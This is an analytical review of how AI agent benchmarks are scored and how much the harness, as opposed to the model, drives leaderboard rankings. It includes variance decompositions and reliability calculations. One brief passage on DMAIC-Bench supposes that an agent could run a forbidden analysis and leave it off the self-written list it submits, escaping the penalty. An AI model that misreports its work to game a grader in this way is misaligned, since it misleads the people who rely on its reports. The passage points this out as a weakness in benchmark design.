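USACOArena lets agents revise and resubmit a program after the server returns a verdict such as "wrong answer". Each failed submission adds 100 penalty credits, which are used only to rank agents with equal scores. When Zhou and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on individual problems to gauge their difficulty, one accepted solution came after 32 submissions. An agent can't guess its way through a hidden set of tests as it could through a question with three possible answers, but a score earned this way measures what it can do with repeated feedback from the grader, and doesn't show that it would know when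 its code was correct.

DMAIC-Bench requires the agent to submit two files, a list of the analyses it ran and a written report for the plant's quality manager. Only the list counts towards the score. An agent loses credit for running an analysis that a failed check had ruled out, even if its report rejects the result. Peng and colleagues had quality-improvement specialists review a sample of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course. Agents made 17% of these decisions correctly by the automatic scorer's standard and 50% by the specialists' standard, which took the reports into account. A plant manager who sees only the report would probably care more about the specialists' figure.

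The agent writes the list of analyses itself, and the steward's log records which data the agent received but not what it calculated. An agent that ran a ruled-out analysis and left it off the list might therefore avoid the penalty.

| Benchmark | Where the rules are | What the agent can reach | What it submits | Limits | What can differ between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACOArena | Prompt | Problems, test results, hints, rivals' scores | Code, with repeat attempts | 20 million credits | Tokens per credit |
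| Era by Eon | Question; the agent finds the tools | Its own read-only copy of the company's data | One answer per question | 25 turns, 40 calls, 8,000 characters per reply | Tokens and money used |
| DMAIC-Bench | Instruction; some thresholds only in refusals | Data batches on request, no network | List of analyses and a report | 16–28 questions, 72–126 minutes | Reasoning setting, provider's speed |
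| AstaBench | Task instructions | Papers from before a cut-off, or a notebook for running code | Answer in the task's format | Date cut-offs; cost reported beside the score | Tools (with labels), cost |
| MCP-Universe | Task prompt and tool descriptions | Live services | Answer or a change to a service | Usually only the relevant servers | Data on the day of the run |

### What a budget charges for

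An equal budget in one unit is usually unequal in others. USACOArena gives every agent 20 million credits and charges for tokens in line with each model's market price. At the prices Zhou and colleagues used, a million output tokens cost $15.00 from Claude Sonnet 4 and $1.10 from DeepSeek-V3, so the same credits bought nearly 14 times as much output from DeepSeek. This comparison is useful to a buyer with a fixed amount of money, but not to someone who wants to know which model reasons better with the same amount of text.

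Agents spend almost all their credits on tokens, although the paper's subtitle is about paying for every decision. A hint costs between 500 and 1,500 credits, and testing code costs 10. Even Qwen3-235B, which spent the most on hints, used about 95% of its credits on tokens. Time can also cost credits, but Zhou and colleagues set that charge to zero when comparing models from different companies, because network delays would have made the comparison unfair.

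They also varied the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 13.2 to 8.3 with half the credits and was 13.0 with double, which they interpret as a sign that ability limited its score at the normal budget. The results for GPT-5-Codex make this less convincing. It scored 12.0 in the main experiment but only 4.3 with either half or double the credits. Extra credits are unlikely to have done that much harm. The main scores average five runs and the others only three, so chance could account for much of the drop, and perhaps for some of Gemini's too.

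DMAIC-Bench has no cap on turns. The agent is allowed 16 to 28 questions about the factory, which it puts to a "process owner" played by the steward from a fixed list of facts. Requests for data don't count towards this limit. The time limit is 270 seconds for each question allowed, or 72 to 126 minutes in total. Only one of 1,261 first attempts timed out, so the limit hardly penalised models with slow providers, although the median run took under 3 minutes with GPT-6 Astra and 58 minutes with Qwen3.8-max. Reasoning effort may have mattered more. Peng and colleagues used the same harness for every model but left this setting at each provider's default, so the scores compare the models at those defaults.

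### Page length under a cap on calls

Caps on tool calls look neutral, but what they allow depends on how much the server returns each time. In the bus task, the agent needs one call for the rules, one to submit and enough calls to read 230 rows. If a page holds p rows, the total is

2 + ⌈230/p⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Under a cap of ten calls, the possibilities include these:

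| Rows per page | Pages | Calls needed | Calls to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 50 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 | Cannot finish |

Suppose agent X always gets the date format wrong once, corrects it and then calculates the rates perfectly. Agent Y never gets the date wrong but miscounts one table in three. With 50 rows per page, X needs eight calls and solves the task every time, while Y solves it two-thirds of the time. With 30 rows per page, X needs 11 calls, which exceeds the cap, so it always fails, while Y still succeeds two-thirds of the time. Changing only the page size reverses the ranking. With fewer than 29 rows per page, no agent could read the whole table within the cap.

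Both agents face the same server in each case, so the comparison is fair in the narrow sense, but page length changes which ability it tests. With long pages, the score mostly reflects whether an agent can work out a rate, and with short pages, whether it can avoid wasting even one call.

A benchmark author can reduce the problem by running a reference solution through the actual tools and setting the call cap at, say, twice the number of calls it needs. The author can also limit the total data returned instead of the number of calls. Neither method is entirely safe on a live server, because the company that runs it can change the page length at any time.

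Something similar may have affected the Era by Eon results. With 40 calls of 8,000 characters each, an agent can read at most 320,000 characters per question. An agent that makes only one call per turn runs out of turns after 25 calls and 200,000 characters. The questions that all nine models found hardest included the longest recorded phone call and the total time of all calls, and no model found the median time to resolve a support ticket. Gruenbaum and colleagues conclude that models struggle with exhaustive calculations over many records. But short replies and a cap on calls would also lower scores most on these questions, unless a tool can do the calculation itself. Their audit established that the facts were reachable, but not that an agent could collect enough of them in 40 calls.

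Of 891 runs, 106 ended before the agent gave an answer, and the published results don't divide these by cause. They matter for the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave an answer and was correct 69 times out of 99. Claude Opus 5 was correct 67 times and wrong once, but it gave no usable answer in 21 runs. Three more correct answers from those 21 would have put it ahead. (The difference between the two was too small to be statistically reliable in any case.)

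### Whether the controls worked

A specification is good evidence of what the authors intended, but it can't show that the limits held during the runs. In DMAIC-Bench, the only run that timed out was on a case with 16 questions, for which the listed limit is 72 minutes. The run didn't stop at that limit but continued to 144 minutes, exactly twice as long. The runs may have used a doubled limit, which would be harmless if it applied to every model.

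Peng and colleagues also report that the steward's logs contain no unauthorised access to withheld data. This is stronger evidence than a description of the safeguards, because it comes from the runs themselves. However, the steward runs inside the agent's own container and logs only requests made to it, so if an agent had found the data some other way, the evidence would be in the recording of its terminal session.

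AstaBench's labels have the same limitation. An agent in the "custom interface" class is supposed to search only papers from before the cut-off, but the label can't show that it did so on every question. Checking that requires the record of its searches.

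## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

Running every model in one harness makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much the harness contributed to their scores. Measuring that requires running the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks. In some experiments so far, changing the harness moved a model's score by more than ten points, while in others it made no detectable difference.

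Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the choice of harness often matters more than the choice of model, at least on long tasks and among models of similar ability. They support this with their own experiment and with figures from public leaderboards. The experiment is much better evidence because its tasks, time limits and grading stayed the same.

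### Three models in three harnesses

The experiment used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, whose scores on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026 were within a point of one another. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per task.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history in the context, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, converts error messages to a standard format and retries failed calls. The full harness adds a self-check after every step, checks for repeated actions, validates the output and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

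| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 percentage points apart. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an average variance of 18.48 squared percentage points for the same model's scores across harnesses and 2.37 for different models' scores within the same harness, a ratio of 7.8.

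Both averages include the interaction, which is the variance that arises when a harness helps some models more than others. The paper also sets out a cleaner split:

total variance = model + harness + interaction

Here the model part is the variance of the models' average scores, the harness part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, and the interaction is the remainder. The paper gives no interaction figure for the experiment, but the nine scores in the table imply

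19.04 = 0.56 + 16.67 + 1.81

so the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance, the interaction for 10% and the model for 3%. The interaction part includes chance variation between runs, but that was small. The two runs of a pairing never differed by more than one point.

For ranking models, the interaction between model and harness matters more than the large harness part, because a harness that added ten points to every model would leave their order unchanged. In this experiment the interaction is about three times the model part. GPT-5.4 scores highest in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one.

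Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six ranking reversals out of nine possible (three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of harnesses). Three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one extra task solved in one of two runs. Those gaps are ties in the first run, so that run alone shows only three reversals. The other gaps are mostly two or three points on 100 tasks, so a different sample of tasks could change some of those rankings too.

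The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models of similar strength and harnesses that differed widely. Leaving out the minimal harness would lower the ratio to about 3.3, and adding a much weaker model would lower it further. They don't claim that the ratio is universal. The experiment also can't show which feature of a harness helped, because each step up changed several features at once.

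Public leaderboard scores for the same model also differ between harnesses, but nobody controlled these comparisons. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. This 9.5-point gap is nearly twice the range of the top six models' scores in SEAL. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, depending on the harness. Different teams built these harnesses with different amounts of money and effort, and the runs may have differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the variation the harness caused.

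### Fifteen customer-service tasks and a rerun

The code for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, comes with four harnesses, and a single setting selects among them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) changed only that setting. They ran three models in each harness on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
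|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling (the model's built-in format for calls) | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (adds worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (actions written as text) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct (reasoning, then an action) | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by 0.267, or four tasks, across harnesses. It tied with Sonnet in the Act harness and came last in ReAct. But when the team repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with nothing changed, two tasks that had failed now passed, and the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change half the size of the largest harness effect in the table.

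With 15 tasks, each task is worth 6.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval around a score of 0.733 runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.89. Comparing harnesses on the same tasks is more precise, but still inconclusive here. GPT-4o did better with tool-calling than with ReAct on six tasks and worse on two. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time. The difference would have reached the usual 5% significance threshold only if all of those eight tasks had favoured the same harness.

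The most suggestive pattern is that ReAct came last for all three models. If the harnesses were equally good, the same one would come last all three times in about one in 16 experiments (ignoring ties), and someone looking for patterns afterwards would have found others just as striking. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues treat the results as estimates only. They note that the harness explains more of the variance than the model, 2.9% against 0.8%, but with four harnesses and only three models, chance alone would make the harness explain more by a ratio of three to two on average. The sample is large enough to show that a leaderboard based on single runs of 15 tasks would be unreliable, but not to show which harness is best or how much the choice matters.

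The same paper has a much clearer result from ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of its authors built. The task resembles the bus example. An agent fetches pages of trade records through three MCP tools, removes duplicates and submits a clean table. In the original harness, ordinary code handles retries, paging, duplicates and submission, which leaves the model almost nothing to decide. On one task with five versions of the data, seven models submitted identical tables and all got perfect scores.

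Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then kept the MCP tools the same but switched to a second harness that left all this work to the models. Four models still got perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. A leaderboard based on the original harness would have shown all seven models tied, mostly because of the harness.

Without the harness's help, a benchmark can test how well a model copies out long lists of records as much as the ability it is meant to measure, so removing that help doesn't isolate the model's judgement. In the second harness, the model has to write out every record again, at about 54 tokens each. On a task with 750 records, this exceeded the models' output limit, and the best of six models scored 0.127. Llama could fetch most of the records in a harness that handled the copying, but submitted an empty table when it had to copy them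 itself.

### Five harnesses for small models

Harness effects were largest among models small enough to run on a home computer. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses. The models had to produce files such as reports, cleaned data or short programs for 18 tasks, and software checked the files. Each run was scored on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 for any run that hit its time limit.

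| Harness | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.762 | 0.968 |
| pi | 0.172 | 0.409 | 0.714 | 0.893 |
| goose | 0.186 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.718 |
| OpenCode | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.632 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.150 |

At every model size, the best and worst harnesses scored at least 0.56 apart. Mingbird came first each time, but Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird, the tasks and the checking program. Its lead over goose, the rival they had named in advance, was statistically significant at the smallest and largest sizes after correction for multiple tests. At 3.7 billion parameters, its lead over another harness, pi, was only 0.005 on the tasks where both had a valid run. When two reviewers scored 60 of the outputs without knowing which harness had produced them, goose scored slightly higher than Mingbird,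 but the difference was well within the margin of error.

The transcripts show a cause for some of the gap. The test computer ran Windows, and the path to the working folder contained a space. In pi, a model has to write a shell command to list a folder, and the smallest model kept leaving out the quotation marks that the path needed. On one task it sent an identical failing command 273 times, until the error messages filled its context. Mingbird blocks repeated calls and has a separate tool for listing folders, and the same model scored 0.786 on that task there. When Wang and Huang switched off one of Mingbird's rules against repetition, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411, and it produced none of the required files on eight of the 18 tasks.

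Mini-SWE-agent failed for a different reason. It requires every reply to contain a shell command in a particular format, and ends the run if the model keeps getting the format wrong. It ended 15 of 18 runs this way with the smallest model and 16 of 18 with the largest. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether those models could do the tasks.

The exact scores varied between rounds of testing. Mingbird's average with the smallest model was 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three rounds, although its lead over goose was similar in both rounds that included goose. The experiment also can't show whether harnesses matter less as models improve, and Wang and Huang cite conflicting evidence on that question. In one experiment, the most capable model gained the most from a better harness. According to Wang and Huang's summary of *Beyond the Model* (2026), which tested ten models in two harnesses,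 stronger models gained less on software repair but more on open-ended programming.

### When changing the harness makes little difference

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found little difference between harnesses, which is close to the opposite of the results so far. It compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. Over two runs each, Claude Code passed 353 and 354 tasks, mini-SWE-agent 355 and 348, and OpenCode 352 and 355. The confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than two points between any two of them. Changing the harness altered the result on about 5% of tasks, roughly the same share as rerunning the same harness.

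This is fairly strong evidence of no important difference on those tasks. The paper's other results are less precise. For example, the three harnesses passed 19, 20 and 20 of 50 command-line tasks, but a sample that small could miss a difference of several percentage points.

*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs language models, tested whether leading models do better in their developers' own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code. The benchmark has 53 tasks, so these gaps are one task and three tasks. They are too small to show that mini-SWE-agent is better, but they are hard to reconcile with a large advantage for the developers' harnesses.

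The experiments may disagree because the worst harness fit the models worse in some experiments than in others. The three-by-three experiment included a deliberately bare harness, the original ComtradeBench harness did the models' work for them, and mini-SWE-agent required a format that small models couldn't produce. A strong model may have few such problems in any competent harness.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found substantial differences among seven harnesses on coding tasks with each of three models. Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three. If that pattern were common, buyers would have good reason to care about the harness, but comparing models in a single harness might still rank them correctly.

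### Changing one setting or one tool

Experiments that compare whole harnesses rarely reveal which part made the difference. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, instead kept one harness and varied its settings. Their agents had to find and run a specialised scientific model, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift from images. The main score was the share of the gap that the agent closed between the language model working alone and the scientific model:

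G = (S − B) / (R − B)

where S is the agent's score, B is the language model's score alone and R is the scientific model's score.

The team varied the information in the prompt, the way the agent reasoned, the strength of the instruction to check its work, the time limit and the size of the language model. They tried all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs. Information had the largest effect on all three tasks where G applies. The gap between the best and worst levels of information was 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. The large effect of information partly reflects the levels the team chose, since the highest level was a full recipe for the task.

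More time raised the large model's score but lowered the scores of the small and medium ones, perhaps because those models spent the extra time pursuing a poor approach until they had something to submit. For Claude Sonnet 5, which the team tested separately, the time limit mattered more than the information. The choice of time limit can therefore favour one model even when every model gets the same limit.

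Wiedmann and colleagues also tried adding a single tool, which scored the agent's current answer against the reference solution. It raised scores for both models they tested, on every task. The share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against some reference roughly tripled with the tool, but rose only from 19% to 22% with stronger instructions to check and no tool. A real benchmark couldn't offer this tool without giving away too much, but the result shows that adding one tool can change an agent's behavior much more than adding a paragraph of instructions.

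Fewer experiments change only the form of the tool interface. Wang and Huang cite one by Alier Forment and colleagues, who compared MCP tools with command-line tools across seven harnesses and five models. Its conclusion is its title, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, but it covers only one software task. Luo and colleagues found on MCP-Universe that the number of tools can also matter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention a similar case from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and reported that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it is a company's account of its own product.

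### Locked, native and factorial comparisons

Researchers disagree about which harness makes a comparison between models fair. A locked comparison uses one specified harness for every model. A native comparison runs each model in its developer's own harness. A factorial comparison runs every model in every harness. Two models from the three-by-three experiment show how much the choice can matter:

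| Comparison | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the minimal harness | 55.0% | 52.5% | GPT-5.4 by 2.5 |
| Both in the full harness | 63.5% | 65.5% | GLM-5.1 by 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in full, GLM-5.1 in minimal | 63.5% | 52.5% | GPT-5.4 by 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in minimal, GLM-5.1 in full | 55.0% | 65.5% | GLM-5.1 by 10.5 |

The last two rows are like a native comparison in which one developer has the better harness. The gap is large, but most of it comes from the harness rather than the models. The first two rows avoid that problem, but the better model still differs between them.

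With a locked harness, any difference in scores comes from how the models performed in that harness. But the harness may suit one model better than another, and the mismatch can be severe, as it was for the small models that failed in mini-SWE-agent. The problem seems smaller among leading models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested models in one shared harness with small adjustments for each model family, and its scores matched published ones, within the margin of error, for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. Such adjustments are a sensible compromise, provided that they change only the format of the model's requests and don't add advice or extra attempts.

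Testing a model in its native harness, the agent software made by its own developer, gives a better idea of what a customer will get. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, on which companies' models did best with their own agent software. But a native score also reflects the developer's engineering, and possibly its preparation for the test. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, for example, an automatically improved harness raised every model's score, but it had been improved using feedback from the same tasks as the final test. The paper rightly warns against treating those gains as a fair win.

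To make native results easier to interpret, Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every entry to include a "Harness Card" that lists its tools, limits, memory, retries, checks and permissions. Readers could then see that two entries differ, but not how much of the gap in their results the difference caused.

A factorial comparison can answer that question for the harnesses it includes. It needs repeated runs, because otherwise the interaction is hard to separate from chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in its scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. The three-by-three experiment needed 1,800 attempts, three times as many as a locked comparison of the same models, although the final runs cost only about $216. Longer tasks, more models and more repeats would soon make the experiment too expensive for many teams.

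*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write programs that check agents' work, runs 19 models in one common harness and adds 17 other pairings of model and harness, including models in their developers' harnesses and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code. At one attempt per task on 222 tasks, that comes to 7,992 attempts, compared with 25,308 for running all 19 models in all six harnesses. For most benchmarks, running every model in one common harness and the leading models in several others is probably the best use of a limited budget. This design can't estimate every interaction between model and harness, but it can show whether the top of the ranking depends on the harness.

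### The case for one shared framework

Zhu and colleagues want the locked comparison to become the default across benchmarks. Benchmark developers would supply instructions with an automatic test of success, tools with clearly described inputs and effects, and an environment that resets to a fixed state. A shared framework would supply the rest, including the memory, the handling of tool calls and the loop that runs the agent. They suggest building it on smolagents, an open-source library from Hugging Face. This is practical, since the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already moved several benchmarks to a harness based on smolagents.

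Zhu and colleagues compare the framework to a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce real flight but lets engineers test different wings under the same conditions. They reject using a leading product such as Claude Code as the common harness because its developer has tuned it for its own models. A rival model's score would partly measure how well it works with software designed for other models.

The same argument is a problem for a neutral harness. Unlike a wing in a wind tunnel, a model can adapt to its harness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train models to work with their own software, so a harness that no developer designed may still be closer to what some models were trained on. If the framework became popular, developers would also have a reason to train for it, and a high score might then be weaker evidence of how a model performs elsewhere.

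The proposal would let researchers use custom harnesses if they follow the same rules for calling models, handling tools and storing memory, and Zhu and colleagues say the scores would remain directly comparable. The three-by-three experiment gives reason to doubt this. Its improved and full harnesses share the same context management and tool descriptions and differ mainly in checking and recovery. Moving from the improved harness to the full one still added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Comparable scores would require everyone to use the same harness, including its checks and retries.

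Version numbers solve part of the problem of keeping a standard up to date. Each score would be labeled with the version that produced it, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. But if a new version reversed the ranking of two models, readers couldn't tell from the version numbers which ranking was more informative.

Zhu and colleagues accept that a controlled test is less realistic than everyday use. They compare it to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. For agents, whether this holds depends on why the agent failed. The model with 4.7 billion parameters scored 0.150 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.968 in Mingbird on the same tasks. A shared framework could guard against such cases by including two or three quite different harnesses and reporting the ranking in each, though this would cost two or three times as much.

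## Which leaderboard rankings hold up under reanalysis

Controlled experiments on harnesses cover few models and tasks. Public leaderboards cover many more, and at least one tests some of its models in more than one harness. Its results are incomplete, but they allow rough estimates of how much a model ranking depends on the harness.

### One model in two harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead authors as *AI Agents That Matter*, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. The paper's survey of earlier results found that only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for four or more of these models in the same harness.

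For most benchmarks the team used a harness that other researchers had built for that kind of task. On several they also ran a general-purpose harness of their own, the "generalist", which they built on smolagents. The same model often scored very differently in two harnesses:

| Benchmark | Model | One harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | GPT-5 | SeeAct, 42.3% | Browser-Use, 32.0% |
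| Online Mind2Web | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SeeAct, 28.3% | Browser-Use, 38.3% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results from their code) | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent, 51.1% | Generalist, 35.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 software issues) | o4-mini, low reasoning | SWE-Agent, 54% | Generalist, 6% |
| GAIA (research questions) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | Open Deep Research, 35.8% | Generalist, 64.2% |

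Changing the harness can change how models rank. On Online Mind2Web, ten models (counting each reasoning setting separately) have scores in both the SeeAct and Browser-Use harnesses. GPT-5 ranks first in SeeAct and sixth in Browser-Use. The published scores imply a rank correlation of about 0.04 between the two orders, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Kapoor and colleagues observe that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. That holds for every model except GPT-4.1, which scored six points higher in Browser-Use.

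On SWE-bench Verified Mini, four models tied at 54% in SWE-Agent. In the generalist harness, the same four scored between 6% and 46%.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that generalist harnesses are much less accurate than specialised ones. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. But on GAIA, the generalist harness scored higher for six of the nine models with results in both harnesses. Kapoor and colleagues left the GAIA results out of their main analysis because some runs were missing.

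The team could afford only one run for most combinations and skipped some entirely. For example, testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would have cost about $20,000. On a 50-task benchmark, a gap of two or three tasks could easily be chance, but o4-mini's gap of 24 tasks could not. Readers can't tell from individual gaps how much to trust a given ranking.

### Signal and noise in a ranking

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Suppose a school ranks students by their marks on several essay questions, and several examiners mark each essay. The theory treats the students as the object being ranked, and the questions and examiners as conditions that could have been different.

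Signal is the part of the differences between students that would persist with other questions and examiners. Noise is anything that could reorder the students if the conditions changed. For example, a student may happen to know one topic well, or an examiner may like one student's style. An examiner who takes ten marks off everybody adds no noise to the ranking, because the order stays the same.

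On a leaderboard, models take the place of students, tasks the place of questions, and harnesses the place of examiners. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

R = M / (M + T/t + H/h + L/(t × h))

Here t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. M is the variance between models in their average success across tasks and harnesses of the kind tested. T is the variance from models being good at different tasks, and H is the variance from some models benefiting more than others from a particular harness. L is the leftover variance, including chance differences between runs. R ranges from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all signal).

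Hardy and colleagues measure these variances on the log-odds scale, which stretches percentages so that the effects of model, task and harness can be added together. On that scale, L for a single pass-or-fail result is fixed at π²/3, about 3.29.

In an invented example, let M = 1, T = 1, H = 0.5 and L = 3.29. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, R is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.03), or about 0.77. Other designs give these results:

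| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.88 |

Adding tasks reduces T/t and L/(t × h) but not H/h, so with two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 0.80 however many tasks are added. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 tasks and five harnesses raises reliability above 0.80.

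Reliability also depends on how much the models being compared differ. If the models in the example were more alike, with M at 0.25, the reliability of the design with 50 tasks and two harnesses would drop from 0.77 to 0.45. A benchmark that separated the models of 2024 well may therefore be unable to rank today's leading models, even if its tasks haven't changed.

The calculation changes if the object being ranked is a pairing of model and harness, in other words an agent. Differences between harnesses then count as signal, because a buyer of the whole agent benefits from a good harness. Suppose the harnesses differ in average success with a variance of 0.5, and the variance from harnesses suiting different tasks is 1. With 50 tasks, the reliability of the ranking of agents is

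(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / (2 + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50) ≈ 0.95

So the same set of results can rank agents very reliably and the models inside them much less so.

### Rankings of agents and rankings of models

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern throughout the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had by then grown to 29,923 runs covering 54 models (again counting each reasoning setting separately) and 13 harnesses. The table gives their central estimates.

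| Benchmark | Models | Harnesses | Pairs tested | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench, airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
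| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The figures for agents range from 0.935 to 0.994, so the agents would mostly keep their order if they were tested on other tasks of the same kind. The figures depend partly on the statistical method. With the paper's alternative, non-Bayesian estimates, the same formula gives about 0.82 to 0.99, which is still high. A high value describes the spread across all the agents, though, and two agents ranked next to each other may still be impossible to tell apart.

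For models, reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding tasks would help very little. Even an unlimited number would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench, and by only 0.005 on Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

Hardy and colleagues also introduce inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely the model rankings from two harnesses would match if both used the same tasks. It is 0.64 in the invented example with 50 tasks. On real benchmarks, their central estimates range from 0.151 for Online Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. The low estimate for Online Mind2Web is consistent with the near-zero correlation between the SeeAct and Browser-Use rankings.

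Hardy and colleagues say that the limit on gains from extra tasks applies at the leaderboard's existing coverage of two or three harnesses per benchmark. However, their numbers fit the formula better with one harness (h = 1). In that case, the formulas for model-ranking reliability and inter-scaffold reliability differ only by a small task term, and the two reported estimates are almost equal at both the low end of the range (0.148 and 0.151) and the high end (0.841 and 0.852). If the estimates do assume h = 1, the model-ranking figures describe a leaderboard that tests each model in one harness, and averaging over more harnesses would raise them. By the same formula, two harnesses would raise CORE-Bench Hard's reliability to about 0.91, while even five would raise Online Mind2Web's to only about 0.46.

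### Two or three harnesses per benchmark

These central estimates are very uncertain, mainly because two or three harnesses are too few to estimate well how much harnesses in general differ. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. For inter-scaffold reliability on Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two harnesses' measurements of models might be almost unrelated or might agree moderately well. On CORE-Bench Hard, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947.

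Many combinations of model and harness are also missing. The USACO data contain 14 such pairs for 13 models, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. Kapoor and colleagues compared 12 models in both harnesses on that benchmark, so most of their comparison, including some of the biggest gaps on the leaderboard, seems to be missing from the reanalysed data.

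Hardy and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts from assumptions about how large each variance is likely to be and adjusts them to fit the results. It can produce an estimate even when there is little data. But only one model was run in both USACO harnesses, so the USACO estimate for models must depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The figures for CORE-Bench Hard are more trustworthy because they draw on 56 pairs and three harnesses.

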